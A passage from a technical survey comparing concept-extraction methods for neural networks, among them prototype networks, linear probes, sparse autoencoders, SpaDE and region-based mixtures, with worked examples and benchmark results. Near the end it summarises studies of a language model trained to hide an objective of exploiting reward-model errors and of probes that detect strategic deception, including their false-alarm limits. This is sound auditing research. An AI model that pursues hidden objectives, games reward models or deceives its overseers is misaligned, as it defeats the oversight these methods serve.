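| Set weights to zero, then retrain the last layer | −0.6 ± 0.6 | 8.4 | No, they regain weight |
| ProtoPDebug | +0.8 ± 10.4 | 93.7 | Not guaranteed |
| Proto-RSet | −0.5 ± 0.7 | 2.1 | Yes |

Retraining the last layer restored most of the accuracy, but partly by using the rejected prototypes again, which the penalty on their weights discourages but does not prevent. ProtoPDebug's results varied widely, and some participants' choices led to far less accurate networks. Proto-RSet is the only one of the four that keeps rejected prototypes out with little loss of accuracy.

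Keeping a prototype out doesn't guarantee that the shortcut is gone. Proto-RSet ensures that the new model does nearly as well on the training data, which in this experiment still contained the coloured squares. Where a square makes a species easier to recognise, that requirement favours models that still detect the square through other prototypes. The encoder also stays the same, so it still represents the squares. An auditor can't tell from a change in accuracy whether the model still uses the shortcut. They would have to paste the squares into clean photographs of other species and measure the spurious score again, as Nauta and colleagues in effect did with the coloured patches.

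## Concepts as points and concepts as directions

Most trained networks have no prototypes to inspect. To find out which concepts such a network uses, an auditor has to search its activations, the latent vectors from one of its layers, and must first assume what form a concept takes there. Dreyer and colleagues' method, PCX, looks for clusters and their centres. Much research on language models assumes instead that a concept is a direction, and that the concept is more strongly present the further an activation extends in that direction.

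### The case for directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of directions, one for each concept present, each multiplied by that concept's strength. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) explains that, if so, linear calculations are enough to read a concept's value and to change it.

Suppose a layer encodes stripes along a direction s and redness along a direction r, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. A bird with stripes of strength 3 and redness of strength 2 has the activation 3s + 2r. We can read the strength of the stripes by taking the dot product of the activation with s, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The answer is 3, however red the bird is. Adding another r to the activation raises the redness to 3 and leaves the stripes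 unchanged.

Representing concepts as directions would suit a neural network. Each neuron in the next layer typically starts by computing a weighted sum of the activation's entries, which is a dot product, so a single neuron can respond to one concept and not the others. This representation is also compact, because twenty directions can represent every combination of twenty concepts that can each be present or absent, and there are more than a million such combinations.

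A layer with 500 entries can have at most 500 directions at right angles to each other. A network can represent more concepts than that if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If the dot product of s and r is 0.1, reading the bird's stripes gives 3 + 2 × 0.1 = 3.2 instead of 3. Such errors stay small if the overlaps are slight and few concepts are present at once.

The simplest way to find a direction is a linear probe. Someone labels a set of inputs according to whether the concept is present, then trains weights w and a constant b so that the score w · x + b is positive for activations x from inputs with the concept and negative for the others. The boundary is flat, so the probe divides latent space into two half-spaces. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. A probe had some success even on a BERT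 model with random weights.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for many directions at once and needs no labels. It has two parts:

code z = g(Wx + b)

reconstruction = Dz + b′

The encoder multiplies the activation by learned weights W, adds a constant and applies a function g that sets most of the results to zero, producing a sparse code. The decoder uses the few nonzero numbers in the code to rebuild the activation from the columns of D, a dictionary that usually has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction while keeping the code sparse. Afterwards, people name each unit of the code by looking at the inputs that activate it. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) mentions units for Hebrew script in a language model and for the shadows of dogs in an image model.

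### The case for points

Some concepts, such as "French horn" and "fish", are alternatives rather than different amounts of one quantity. A network that sorts photographs into classes may gather each class into its own cluster. The natural way to describe a cluster is by its centroid, which is the average of its members, and a distance from that centroid. An auditor can also look at the training examples nearest the centroid, as with any prototype.

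Distances can also be meaningful. Bhalla and colleagues review evidence that networks arrange some concepts along curves where neighbouring points have similar meanings, such as a circle for the days of the week. When they moved a language model's activation from one day's centroid towards the next, the model's answers changed smoothly.

A single direction can't isolate a cluster that lies between others. Suppose a network places three equally large clusters on a line, at 1, 3 and 5, and an auditor wants a unit that is active only for the middle one. Precision is the share of the unit's activations that fall on the right cluster, recall is the share of that cluster that activates it, and

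F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Unit is active where | Clusters that activate it | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0 | 1, 3 and 5 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| x > 2 | 3 and 5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| x > 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| distance from 3 is below 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Half-spaces that face the other way do no better, so 0.67 is the best that a direction can achieve here. Two directions together can pick out the middle cluster, because only that cluster activates both a unit for x > 2 and a unit for x < 4. Two units can also express the distance from 3, as |x − 3| = ReLU(x − 3) + ReLU(3 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) uses a similar identity to build a distance from two ordinary units. The information is therefore available to a method based on directions,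 but an auditor who inspected its units one at a time would find no unit for the middle cluster.

### Each encoder assumes a shape

Hindupur and colleagues show that the choice of g in a sparse autoencoder determines the shape of the region where a unit can be active. If a concept has a different shape in the network, no unit can match it exactly.

| Encoder | How it makes the code sparse | Where a unit is active | Concepts it suits |
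|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sets negative values to zero | A half-space | Separable by a flat boundary |
| JumpReLU | Sets values below a learned threshold to zero | A half-space | Separable by a flat boundary |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest values | Pyramids that share one tip | Separable by angle, with equally many dimensions |
| SpaDE | Compares distances to prototypes | A neighbourhood of a prototype | Separable by distance |

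SpaDE is their own design. It stores a prototype for each unit and computes

code = sparsemax(−λ × squared distance to each prototype)

where λ is a positive number learned in training. Sparsemax turns a list of scores into non-negative numbers that add up to 1, by shifting all the scores by the same amount and setting those that are still negative to zero. Take prototypes at 1, 3 and 5, an input at 3.8 and λ = 0.25. The squared distances are 7.84, 0.64 and 1.44, so the scores are −1.96, −0.16 and −0.36. Adding 0.76 to each makes the second 0.60 and the third 0.40, and leaves the first below zero. The code is therefore 0, 0.60 and 0.40. If the decoder's points are also at 1, 3 and 5, the reconstruction is 0.60 × 3 + 0.40 × 5 = 3.8, which is exact.

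A larger λ makes the neighbourhoods smaller. With λ = 0.25, the unit at 3 is active for inputs between 1 and 5, but with λ = 1 it is active only between 1.75 and 4.25. During training, a penalty pulls each active prototype towards the data, much like the cluster term in ProtoPNet.

To test the effect of shape, Hindupur and colleagues drew points from six round clusters in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin and alternately at distance 1 and distance 3 from it. Each inner cluster lay inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so no straight line could separate it from the rest. The researchers trained the four encoders with 128 units each and looked for the units that best matched each cluster. For an outer cluster, ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE all had units with an F1 of 1. For an inner cluster, SpaDE still reached 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU reached at most 0.5. TopK did rather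 poorly on both.

Training produced the F1 of 0.5, but other half-spaces could have done better. A half-plane that contains an inner cluster and both its outer neighbours has a precision of one third and an F1 of 0.5. A tilted one can contain the inner cluster and only one neighbour, which raises the F1 to about 0.67, as on the line. Even so, no half-plane can match SpaDE here.

A second experiment shows why TopK needs concepts to have the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues made five clusters that spanned from 6 to 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK uses the same number of units for every input, and it explained 80% of the variation within a cluster only when that number exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The other encoders could use more units for clusters with more dimensions.

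The vision experiment used DINOv2, an existing image model, and photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Each encoder had 200 units. SpaDE's best units matched the classes better than the other encoders' best units did, and for four classes (tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump) its best unit had an F1 of 1. Other SpaDE units responded to parts such as fins, hands and church windows. SpaDE also had a perfect unit for each part of speech in a small language model that Hindupur and colleagues trained on an artificial grammar.

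All of these tests favour a method based on distance, because they use mutually exclusive concepts. A point belongs to one cluster, a photograph in this dataset has one class label, and a word in the grammar has one part of speech. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this focus and don't claim that SpaDE is the best encoder in general. They also warn that SpaDE can split a concept into overly narrow cases, and it did divide one of the six clusters in two.

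### When concepts occur together

Many concepts that matter in an audit can occur alongside others. For example, a hospital's stamp can appear on X-rays of healthy or diseased lungs. Suppose a network encodes the body part in an activation's horizontal position (x = 0, 10 or 20) and the stamp in its vertical position (y = 1 if present, y = 0 if not). Suppose also that all six combinations are equally common.

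A clustering method with three prototypes will group the points by x, because the horizontal gaps are ten times as large as the vertical one. Each cluster contains one combination with the stamp and one without. As a detector of the stamp, each cluster has a precision of 1/2, because half of its points have the stamp, and a recall of 1/3, because it covers one of the three combinations with the stamp. Its F1 is 0.4. A single direction pointing straight up, with a threshold at 0.5, has an F1 of 1.

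Adding more prototypes barely helps. With six prototypes, each combination gets its own, and the unit for "x = 10 with the stamp" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. To find the stamp, an auditor would have to notice that three prototypes share it. With twenty independent concepts, covering every combination would take more than a million prototypes.

Bhalla and colleagues put the contrast between the two approaches in geometric terms. Both rebuild an activation as a weighted sum of dictionary entries with non-negative weights:

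- If concepts are directions, the entries have length 1 and the weights can be as large as necessary. The possible reconstructions form a cone, which widens from its tip without end.
- If concepts are points, the entries can lie anywhere, but the weights must add up to 1. The possible reconstructions form the convex hull of the points, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all.

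If the entries are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, and the hull is only the line segment between the two points. The cone contains (3, 3), with a weight of 3 on each entry, but the nearest point in the hull is (0.5, 0.5). A method based on points would need another entry further out to represent the same mixture at greater strength. However, its reconstructions always stay within the range of its stored points, whereas doubling the weight of a direction may produce an activation unlike any the network has computed.

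Because the weights must add up to 1, points also cannot separate concepts that occur together. Bhalla and colleagues prove this for two concepts whose values lie in perpendicular subspaces. Suppose every value of the second concept has length at least δ, and the stored points cover the combined activations to within a distance ε. Then every stored point is at least δ − ε away from any value the first concept could contribute on its own. If y were 1 or 2 in the X-ray example instead of 0 or 1, no point close to the data could represent the part of the body alone, because every point would also contain a value of y. With directions, an auditor can keep the terms for one concept and drop the rest. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that points would also allow this if each concept had its own group of points, with weights that add up to 1 within the group, and the network's activation were the sum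 over groups.

Concepts that lie along a curve are hard to represent either as points or as directions. On a circle of radius 1, the average of two points a quarter turn apart lies only 0.71 from the centre, so averaging two stored points can give a position where no real activation falls. The error is smaller when the points are closer together. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around the circle, the average of two neighbouring days lies 0.90 from the centre.

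A few directions can reconstruct a whole circle if they span the plane that contains it, but then no single unit represents a particular day. Alternatively, each unit may respond to one stretch of the circle. To see which happens, Bhalla and colleagues mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space and trained TopK autoencoders on the mixtures. A compact group of units captured each shape best when about four units were active at a time. When many more were active, the shapes were spread over redundant units that had lost their specificity, and the team found a similar spread in a language model. An autoencoder designed to find directions can therefore end up with units that each respond, imprecisely, to a neighbourhood of points.

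### When either method can find the true concepts

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the network's concepts. As *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out, a low error means only that the codes reproduce the activations. Researchers can check the concepts directly in synthetic data, where they know the true ones, but a real language model has no agreed list to compare with. Some researchers have therefore asked when the concepts are identifiable, meaning that only one set of concepts could have produced the activations.

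In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) derive a condition under which data determine concept directions, which they treat as entries in a dictionary. They assume that each activation is a weighted sum of at most s entries and that any such combination can occur. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its entries that are linearly dependent, which means that at least one is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2s, unlimited data determine the dictionary except for the order and scale of its entries.

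An activation can sometimes be decomposed into concept directions in more than one way. For example, three concepts in a plane could have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal between them, scaled to length 1. The activation (1, 1) could then contain the first two concepts at strength 1 each, or only the third at strength 1.41. Any two of the directions are linearly independent but all three are not, so the spark, the size of the smallest linearly dependent set, is 3. This guarantees a unique decomposition if only one concept can be present at a time. The same guarantee for two concepts at a time would require a spark of at least 5, which is impossible in a plane.

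Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't enforce this condition, though Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it after training. Computing the spark exactly is impractical for a large dictionary, but it is at least 1 + 1/μ, where μ is the largest overlap (the absolute value of the dot product) between any two entries scaled to length 1. For ten concepts at a time, this bound guarantees the condition only if every overlap is below 1/19, or about 0.053. Trained dictionaries may often fail this check. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites evidence that they tend to contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, whose overlap is close to 1, because most encoders allow only positive codes.

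Squires and Ravikumar use a 1968 theorem by Yakowitz and Spragins to show that their framework also covers activations drawn from a fixed number of Gaussian clusters with different centres. Two different sets of such clusters can't produce the same overall distribution, so unlimited data determine the clusters up to their labels. This guarantee assumes that each activation comes from exactly one cluster. Both guarantees depend on the network arranging its concepts in the assumed way, and an auditor can't use either one to check whether it does.

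Nelson and colleagues study a weaker requirement, which an auditor can test on a real model, that two autoencoders trained separately on the same activations should learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. If they don't, at least one of them has failed to find the true concepts. A stable dictionary alone isn't enough. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, a second encoder can rebuild the activations just as accurately while activating different units. Two auditors could therefore agree on the list of concepts but disagree about which ones are present in a given input.

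They identify four conditions under which the results become nearly unique:

- The reconstruction error is low.
- The data cover the activations densely.
- Concepts that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions.
- Concepts occur in varied combinations.

The last condition matters for shortcuts. If a stamp appears on every pneumonia X-ray and nowhere else, the activations contain nothing that would lead an autoencoder to separate the stamp from the disease. Nelson and colleagues also changed the standard TopK design to meet the conditions more closely, which made its results more stable and its reconstructions more accurate.

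Concepts can be stable across training runs and still be the wrong ones. In the X-ray example, three prototypes would group the points by body part every time and miss the stamp.

### Choosing between a point and a direction

In some networks the choice makes no difference. The squared distance between an activation x and a prototype p is

|x|² − 2 x · p + |p|²

where |x| is the length of x. If all activations and prototypes have length 1, this equals 2 − 2 x · p, so the nearest prototype is also the one with the largest dot product. A squared distance below 0.5, for example, is the same condition as a dot product above 0.75. Prototype networks that compare vectors by angle, as in Willard and colleagues' most accurate models, therefore read their prototypes as directions. The two methods come apart when lengths vary, as they did in Hindupur and colleagues' six clusters.

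Which method is more faithful depends on how the model arranges the concept. A direction misrepresents a class that the model keeps in a cluster surrounded by others. If the model instead represents a stamp by adding something to its representation of the rest of the image, a centroid misrepresents the stamp. One layer may contain both kinds of concept. An auditor with labelled examples can therefore fit a probe and a distance detector for each concept and compare their F1 scores on new inputs. The better detector shows how the layer stores the concept. To test whether the model uses the concept, the auditor has to move activations along the direction, or towards the centroid, and check whether the output changes as expected.

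## How regions and directions compare in tests

SpaDE's tests used mutually exclusive concepts, which suit a method based on distance. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) compared regions with directions in two general-purpose language models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B. Each of its regions has a centroid, as PCX's clusters do, and also its own set of directions.

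### A region, a centroid and an offset

Shafran and colleagues use a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model that describes activations as many overlapping Gaussian clusters. Each cluster is a region, with a centroid and a few directions along which its members differ from one another. An activation x in a region is

x = centroid + W × z + noise

where the columns of W are the region's ten directions and z holds ten numbers, one for the position along each direction. The product W × z is the local offset.

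To assign an activation, the method calculates how likely the activation is under each region, multiplies this by how common the region is, and scales the results to add up to 1. The likelihood depends on the region's width as well as the distance to its centre. Suppose two equally common regions lie on a line, a wide one centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 4 and a narrow one centred at 7 with a standard deviation of 1. An activation at 4 is closer to the narrow region's centre, but it is three standard deviations from that centre and only one from the wide region's, so the wide region gets a share of 93%.

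An activation's shares add up to 1 even when no region fits it. An activation at 40 would belong almost entirely to the wide region, although it lies ten standard deviations from that region's centre. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that an unfamiliar activation can be assigned to a region that describes it badly. This matters to auditors because they often look for rare behaviour. They can guard against such poor fits by also checking the activation's total likelihood, much as PCX flags unusual predictions.

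The researchers trained each mixture on 100 million activations, using two layers of each model and 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. One broad region in Llama covers fiction genres. Moving an activation towards its centroid makes the model more likely to produce words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". One of the region's directions corresponds to fantasy, another to television and a third to detective stories. A narrow region covers the word "National", and its directions separate sports leagues, government bodies and historic registers.

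A theme can also extend over several regions. A language model judged how many of the three nearest neighbours of each of 670 regions shared that region's theme. At least one did for 61% of the regions, and all three did for 20%. The region for surprise, for example, covers only part of a larger neighbourhood of emotions. An auditor who examined only that region could underestimate the role of emotion, just as removing only one of six near-identical wing prototypes would understate the role of the wing.

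### How much of an activation people can interpret

Shafran and colleagues split 50 activations per method into parts and had people or a language model judge whether each part made sense in context. A region gives two parts, the centroid and the offset. A sparse autoencoder gives one part for every active unit. The score weights each part by the length of its vector:

score = total length of the interpretable parts / total length of all parts

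Regions scored 0.96 on average and sparse autoencoders 0.29.

The gap is large, but the two scores come from different procedures. To judge an offset, graduate students compared the text with its ten nearest neighbours inside the region and with the ten farthest members. They accepted the offset if the text and its neighbours clearly shared a concept that the distant members lacked. For the sparse autoencoders, a language model checked whether each active unit's description on the website Neuronpedia related to the text. A unit could fail this check because its description was poor, even if it responded to something sensible. The students' method might have given the same units a higher score.

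The number of parts also affects the score. If a centroid has length 9, an offset has length 3, and only the centroid makes sense, the score is 0.75. A sparse autoencoder with 40 active units of equal length would need 30 fitting descriptions to reach the same score. The gap partly reflects a real advantage of regions, since a person has only two things to check, but it doesn't show that the individual units of a sparse autoencoder are less meaningful.

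The score also doesn't count whatever the parts fail to reconstruct. In layer 6 of Gemma, the mixture with 8,000 regions had about 1.5 times the squared error of the sparse autoencoder (0.90 against 0.59), so its shorter description left out more. In layer 8 of Llama, the mixture's error was much smaller than the autoencoder's (0.004 against 0.023). Shafran and colleagues' table shows that the mixture with 32,000 regions had the lower error in two of the four layers, although they write that sparse autoencoders had the lower error in all settings.

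### Changing one variable inside the model

A plausible description may still be unfaithful, so Shafran and colleagues also ran tests that change activations. Suppose researchers use a method to find the part of an activation that carries a city's continent. They can test the result by taking that part from the activation for Tokyo and putting it into the activation for Paris. If the method found the right part, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still give its language as French.

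The tests covered a city's continent, country and language, and the model's internal record of which option is correct in a multiple-choice question. The table gives the accuracy for Gemma in per cent. DAS is a method that uses labelled examples to learn directions for one variable at a time.

| Variable | Sparse autoencoder | Regions | Regions, centroids only | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | 84.2 |
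| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | 69.7 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | 67.7 |
| Multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 92.0 |

Regions scored higher than sparse autoencoders on all four variables, in Llama as well. For continent, Llama's regions scored 81.6 and its sparse autoencoders 70.6. The gap was smaller on multiple choice, where regions scored 70.5, sparse autoencoders 65.6, and DAS 91.7.

These results are limited evidence about finding unknown faults, because the test measures how cleanly a method isolates a known variable. For both regions and sparse autoencoders, a supervised mask trained on labelled examples determined which components to swap. An auditor would have to name the variable and collect examples of it before following the same procedure.

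The regions also had an advantage in their training data. Shafran and colleagues trained small mixtures on the benchmark's own training examples, with 25 or 50 regions for the city variables and 100 or 250 for multiple choice. They compared the results with published scores for large, general-purpose sparse autoencoders. The scores in the table also come from favourable layers. In Gemma's layer 8, the sparse autoencoder outscored the regions on continent, 66.7 to 56.0.

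A control experiment casts more doubt on the role of geometry. The researchers replaced the mixture with a single factor analyzer, which has one centre and one set of directions for all activations. It scored as high as the mixture on the city variables, so having several regions can't explain the lead of 85.7 to 71.7 on continent. The centroids alone were also enough for these variables, so it seems that either a choice of centroid or a position along shared directions can capture how the layer represents the continent.

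For multiple choice, Gemma's accuracy fell from 80% to 39% with centroids alone and to 35.0% with the single factor analyzer. The method needed both an activation's centroid and its offset, measured along directions that differ from region to region. A prototype explanation that reported only the nearest centroid would have missed most of the information that mattered for this variable, even though the same kind of explanation worked well for continents.

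### Steering towards a centroid

Steering means changing activations while a model writes, in order to change what it writes. With a direction, researchers usually add a multiple of it to the activation. With a centroid, Shafran and colleagues move the activation part of the way there:

new activation = (1 − α) × old activation + α × centroid

Each model continued the opening "I think that" at 15 strengths, and another language model rated the continuations. One rating, from 0 to 2, measured how well the text matched the concept, and another measured how fluent it was. The harmonic mean of the two is low if either is low. For example, ratings of 2 and 0.5 give 0.8, although their ordinary average is 1.25.

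In Gemma, the median score for centroids was about twice that for sparse autoencoders. In Llama it was about a third higher, although layer 8 was an exception. Centroids produced text that was slightly less fluent on average but matched their concepts better. Moving the activation towards a centroid also seems to work better than adding the centroid as a direction, which lowered the mean score in one Gemma layer from 0.24 to 0.12.

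Naming the concept in the prompt beat both methods, and so did ReFT-r1, which learns a direction for each concept from labelled examples. A direction can therefore steer better than a centroid when it is learned from labelled examples. Each unsupervised method was also tested on its own concepts, as described by its own labels, so the centroids may have benefited from concepts that were easier to describe.

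Successful steering is weak evidence that the model normally uses a concept. Steering with α = 0.5 removes half of the original activation, and the centroid of a region about films can make almost any sentence turn to films. To find out whether a model rejected a loan application because of the applicant's age, an auditor has to remove or change the information about age in that case and check whether the decision changes.

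### Regions that contain images and text

Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, applied the same kind of mixture to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, two models that accept images and text. They trained 8,192 regions per layer on activations from captioned photographs, sampling image patches and words in equal numbers. They counted a region as mixed if neither patches nor words made up at least 80% of its members.

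LLaVA had no mixed regions in layer 8, 55 in layer 16 and 472 in layer 29. Qwen had 464 in layer 9, 61 in layer 18 and 128 in layer 27. Kachko and colleagues connect Qwen's early peak to its design, which feeds image information into several early layers. An auditor's choice of layer therefore affects whether a search for a concept in text would also find it in pictures.

The steering results look even better for LLaVA, a vision-language model, than for language models. Moving image activations in layer 8 towards centroids of mostly visual regions gave a median score of 1.31 out of 2, compared with 0.23 for a sparse autoencoder built for vision-language models and 0.09 for difference-in-means, a supervised direction. But the difference-in-means directions came from 72 positive and 72 neutral sentences per concept, without any images, so their low score may be due more to applying text directions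 to image patches than to a weakness of directions in general.

People also rated 80 of the outputs, 20 for each method. The median rating was 1.64 for centroids, 1.43 for prompting, 0.31 for the sparse autoencoder and 0.30 for difference-in-means. Prompting scored slightly higher than centroids in LLaVA (1.84 to 1.81) and much lower in Qwen (0.91 to 1.43). The gap between centroids and the two kinds of direction is probably too large to be due to chance, but 20 outputs per method are too few to rank centroids against prompting. Steering was also less reliable in late layers.

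Another experiment tested whether the regions capture shared meaning. For each of 1,000 ImageNet classes, the researchers took a photograph and a picture of the written class name, and matched the two by comparing activations. In Qwen's layer 27, matching by raw activations was correct 14.9% of the time. Describing each activation by its regions and offsets raised this to 48.6%. In LLaVA, accuracy on the same task stayed below 5%, so this description can't supply a connection between photographs and written names where the model has almost none.

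### Detecting concepts that people have labelled

An auditor who already has examples of a concept needs to know which vector best detects it in new inputs. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of vector. A linear separator is a probe trained on labelled examples. A mean prototype is the average of the positive examples. K-means, a standard clustering method, finds 1,000 centroids without labels, and the researchers picked the one that best matched each concept. They picked a sparse autoencoder unit for each concept in the same way.

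The table gives F1 scores for CLIP on three collections of labelled images. COCO contains everyday scenes, OpenSurfaces covers materials such as leather and glass, and Pascal covers objects and their parts.

| Vector | COCO | OpenSurfaces | Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear separator | 0.791 | 0.557 | 0.824 |
| Mean prototype | 0.718 | 0.546 | 0.792 |
| K-means centroid | 0.701 | 0.533 | 0.786 |
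| Separator trained on a k-means cluster | 0.713 | 0.530 | 0.774 |
| Sparse autoencoder unit | 0.578 | 0.479 | 0.668 |

The supervised separators did best throughout, and k-means centroids beat the sparse autoencoder by 5 to 12 points. However, k-means had an advantage in that comparison because the researchers could choose the best of six layers for each concept, while the only suitable sparse autoencoder covered a single late layer.

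The results also don't show whether points or directions work better. Goldberg and colleagues score each input by its dot product with the centroid, which treats the centroid as a direction instead of measuring the input's distance from it. A more informative comparison is with the separators trained on k-means clusters, which learned to recognise the same clusters without concept labels. On images they did about as well as the centroids, so the supervised separators' lead seems to come from having labels. But on one text dataset, Reddit comments labelled by emotion, the cluster separators did better than the centroids with Llama (0.452 against 0.387).

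How researchers combined scores within an input mattered as much as the kind of vector. A transformer gives every image patch or word its own activation, and most patches that show an object score no higher for it than unrelated patches do. Goldberg and colleagues found the reliable evidence in a few very high scores, which they call SuperActivators. With a version of Llama that accepts images, a separator's F1 on COCO was 0.671 when they averaged the scores of all patches and 0.827 when they used only the highest. Replacing the separator with a k-means centroid, while still using the highest score, lowered F1 to 0.730.

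For most concepts, detection worked best with a threshold that only the top 5% to 10% of the relevant patches or words exceeded. An auditor can therefore trust a very high score more than a moderate one, but a low score for one patch or word does not prove that the concept is absent there. The sparse autoencoder was an exception, since its results hardly changed with a different threshold or when the highest score replaced the average.

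Goldberg and colleagues also asked the model directly whether each concept was present. Its answers had lower F1 scores than k-means centroids of its activations. On COCO, the answers scored 0.686 and the centroid 0.730. For counterclaims and rebuttals in student essays, the answers scored 0.286 and the centroid 0.605.

### What directions have contributed to audits

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find a fault that a model conceals, which is harder than finding an animal in a photograph. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model learned that reward models supposedly prefer recipes with chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

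Three teams found the objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and their techniques included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. The experiment shows that directions can help auditors find a fault that nobody has described to them. It doesn't show how much directions helped, because the successful teams could combine several methods and search the training data directly.

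Probes have done well at the narrower task of detecting deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. The probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chats. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

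A 1% false-alarm rate can be a problem when deceptive responses are rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive and the probe catches 97% of those, then 100,000 responses produce about 97 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of the alarms are correct. A probe is also trained to detect only what its training examples represent, so someone has to suspect deception before building one.

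Outside such experiments, Bhalla and colleagues cite cases in which developers used sparse autoencoders to debug deployed models. Regions have no comparable record. Neither Shafran and colleagues nor Kachko and colleagues report an audit, and the prototype methods that exposed shortcuts were applied to image classifiers. In a direct test, teams would audit a model with a hidden objective without seeing its training data. Some teams would get the model's regions, and others would get the units of a sparse autoencoder.

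### Naming a centroid from its nearest texts

An auditor reads the labels of regions, and a label can mislead in the same way as a picture of a prototype. To name a centroid, Shafran and colleagues give a language model the texts most likely under its region and ask what they have in common. The answer describes what a reader notices in those texts, which may not be the property that led the network to group them.

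Kachko and colleagues present a LLaVA region about rockets, whose label describes space exploration and launch activities. The text snippets printed beside it include "launches his", about a tennis player, and "launches her", about a pop artist. The region seems to respond at least partly to the word "launch", even when the subject isn't space. An auditor who read only the label would not expect the region to include an advertisement for a singer's new perfume.

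The instructions to the labelling model make such mistakes harder to notice. Shafran and colleagues tell the model to give one clear description without listing alternatives, and to offer a concise summary even if the examples are uninformative, so a region without a clear theme still gets a definite label.

The examples are also unusual members of their region. If a region's activations follow a Gaussian with ten independent directions, fewer than one in 5,000 lies within one standard deviation of the centre, because an activation has to be close to average in all ten directions. The likeliest texts come from this small group, so a label based on them may not fit the region's typical member.

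An auditor can test a label by writing new inputs. Suppose the texts nearest to a centroid are all medical questions that begin with "Hello doctor", and the label is "medical questions". The auditor can write medical questions without the greeting and add the greeting to questions about cars. If the car questions fall in the region and the medical questions without the greeting don't, the label is wrong. Nauta and colleagues tested prototypes in the same way.

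Directions need this test just as much. Neuronpedia describes sparse autoencoder units using the inputs that activate them most strongly, and these descriptions may not fit weaker activations. This may be one reason so many descriptions failed to match their context in the comparison that gave 0.96 and 0.29. Bhalla and colleagues give another reason. If several units together represent a curve, such as the circle of weekdays, someone who inspects only one unit may find no meaning or a false one.

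A supervised direction has a name from the start, but its training examples may also contain something else that often appears with the concept. Goldberg and colleagues show a photograph in which a map for the concept "TV" marked books, probably because televisions and books are often in the same rooms. To check for this, an auditor needs pictures of televisions without books and of books without televisions.

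People's judgments about labels aren't a firm standard either. Shafran and colleagues asked annotators whether each of 58 extremes of the regions' local directions reflected meaning or grammatical form. Agreement between annotators averaged 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study's language model agreed with individual annotators somewhat better, at 0.44. On the simpler question of whether a region was broad or narrow, everyone agreed on all 29 samples.

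### Whether a second training run finds the same concepts

Nelson and colleagues require training runs to agree with each other, and Bhalla and colleagues explain why two sparse autoencoders can fail this requirement even when both reconstruct the activations well. On the circle of weekdays, one run might learn a unit that covers Monday and Tuesday, and another a unit that covers Tuesday and Wednesday. Both sets of units can cover the whole circle, but few individual units would match.

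The researchers' remedy is to group units after training. The method records which units are active on each input and estimates whether each pair tends to occur together or exclude each other. In synthetic data, the groups matched the known shapes, and the researchers could use them to recover the circles and other curves. Two auditors might therefore agree on groups more often than on single units. Units that respond to several unrelated things make the grouping less reliable in real models.

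Regions have a similar ambiguity. Rotating a region's ten directions within the space they span doesn't change how well the model fits, so two runs can find the same region but give it different axes. Any labels attached to those axes will then differ too. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the whole local space as the meaningful object when they judge an offset.

The final centroids depend on how training starts. When Shafran and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the initial centroids, the average distance between centroids after training was 72 with random numbers, 108 with k-means clusters and 144 with randomly chosen activations. Random numbers often led to a poor fit, which accounts for some of the difference. The comparison doesn't show how many regions would recur if two runs both started from k-means and differed only by chance.

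Kachko and colleagues report the same rise and fall in the number of mixed regions after changing the number of regions, the number of local directions or the 80% threshold. This supports their conclusions about where images and text meet, but it doesn't establish that a particular region is stable. Two mixtures can have the same number of mixed regions and still divide the activations differently.

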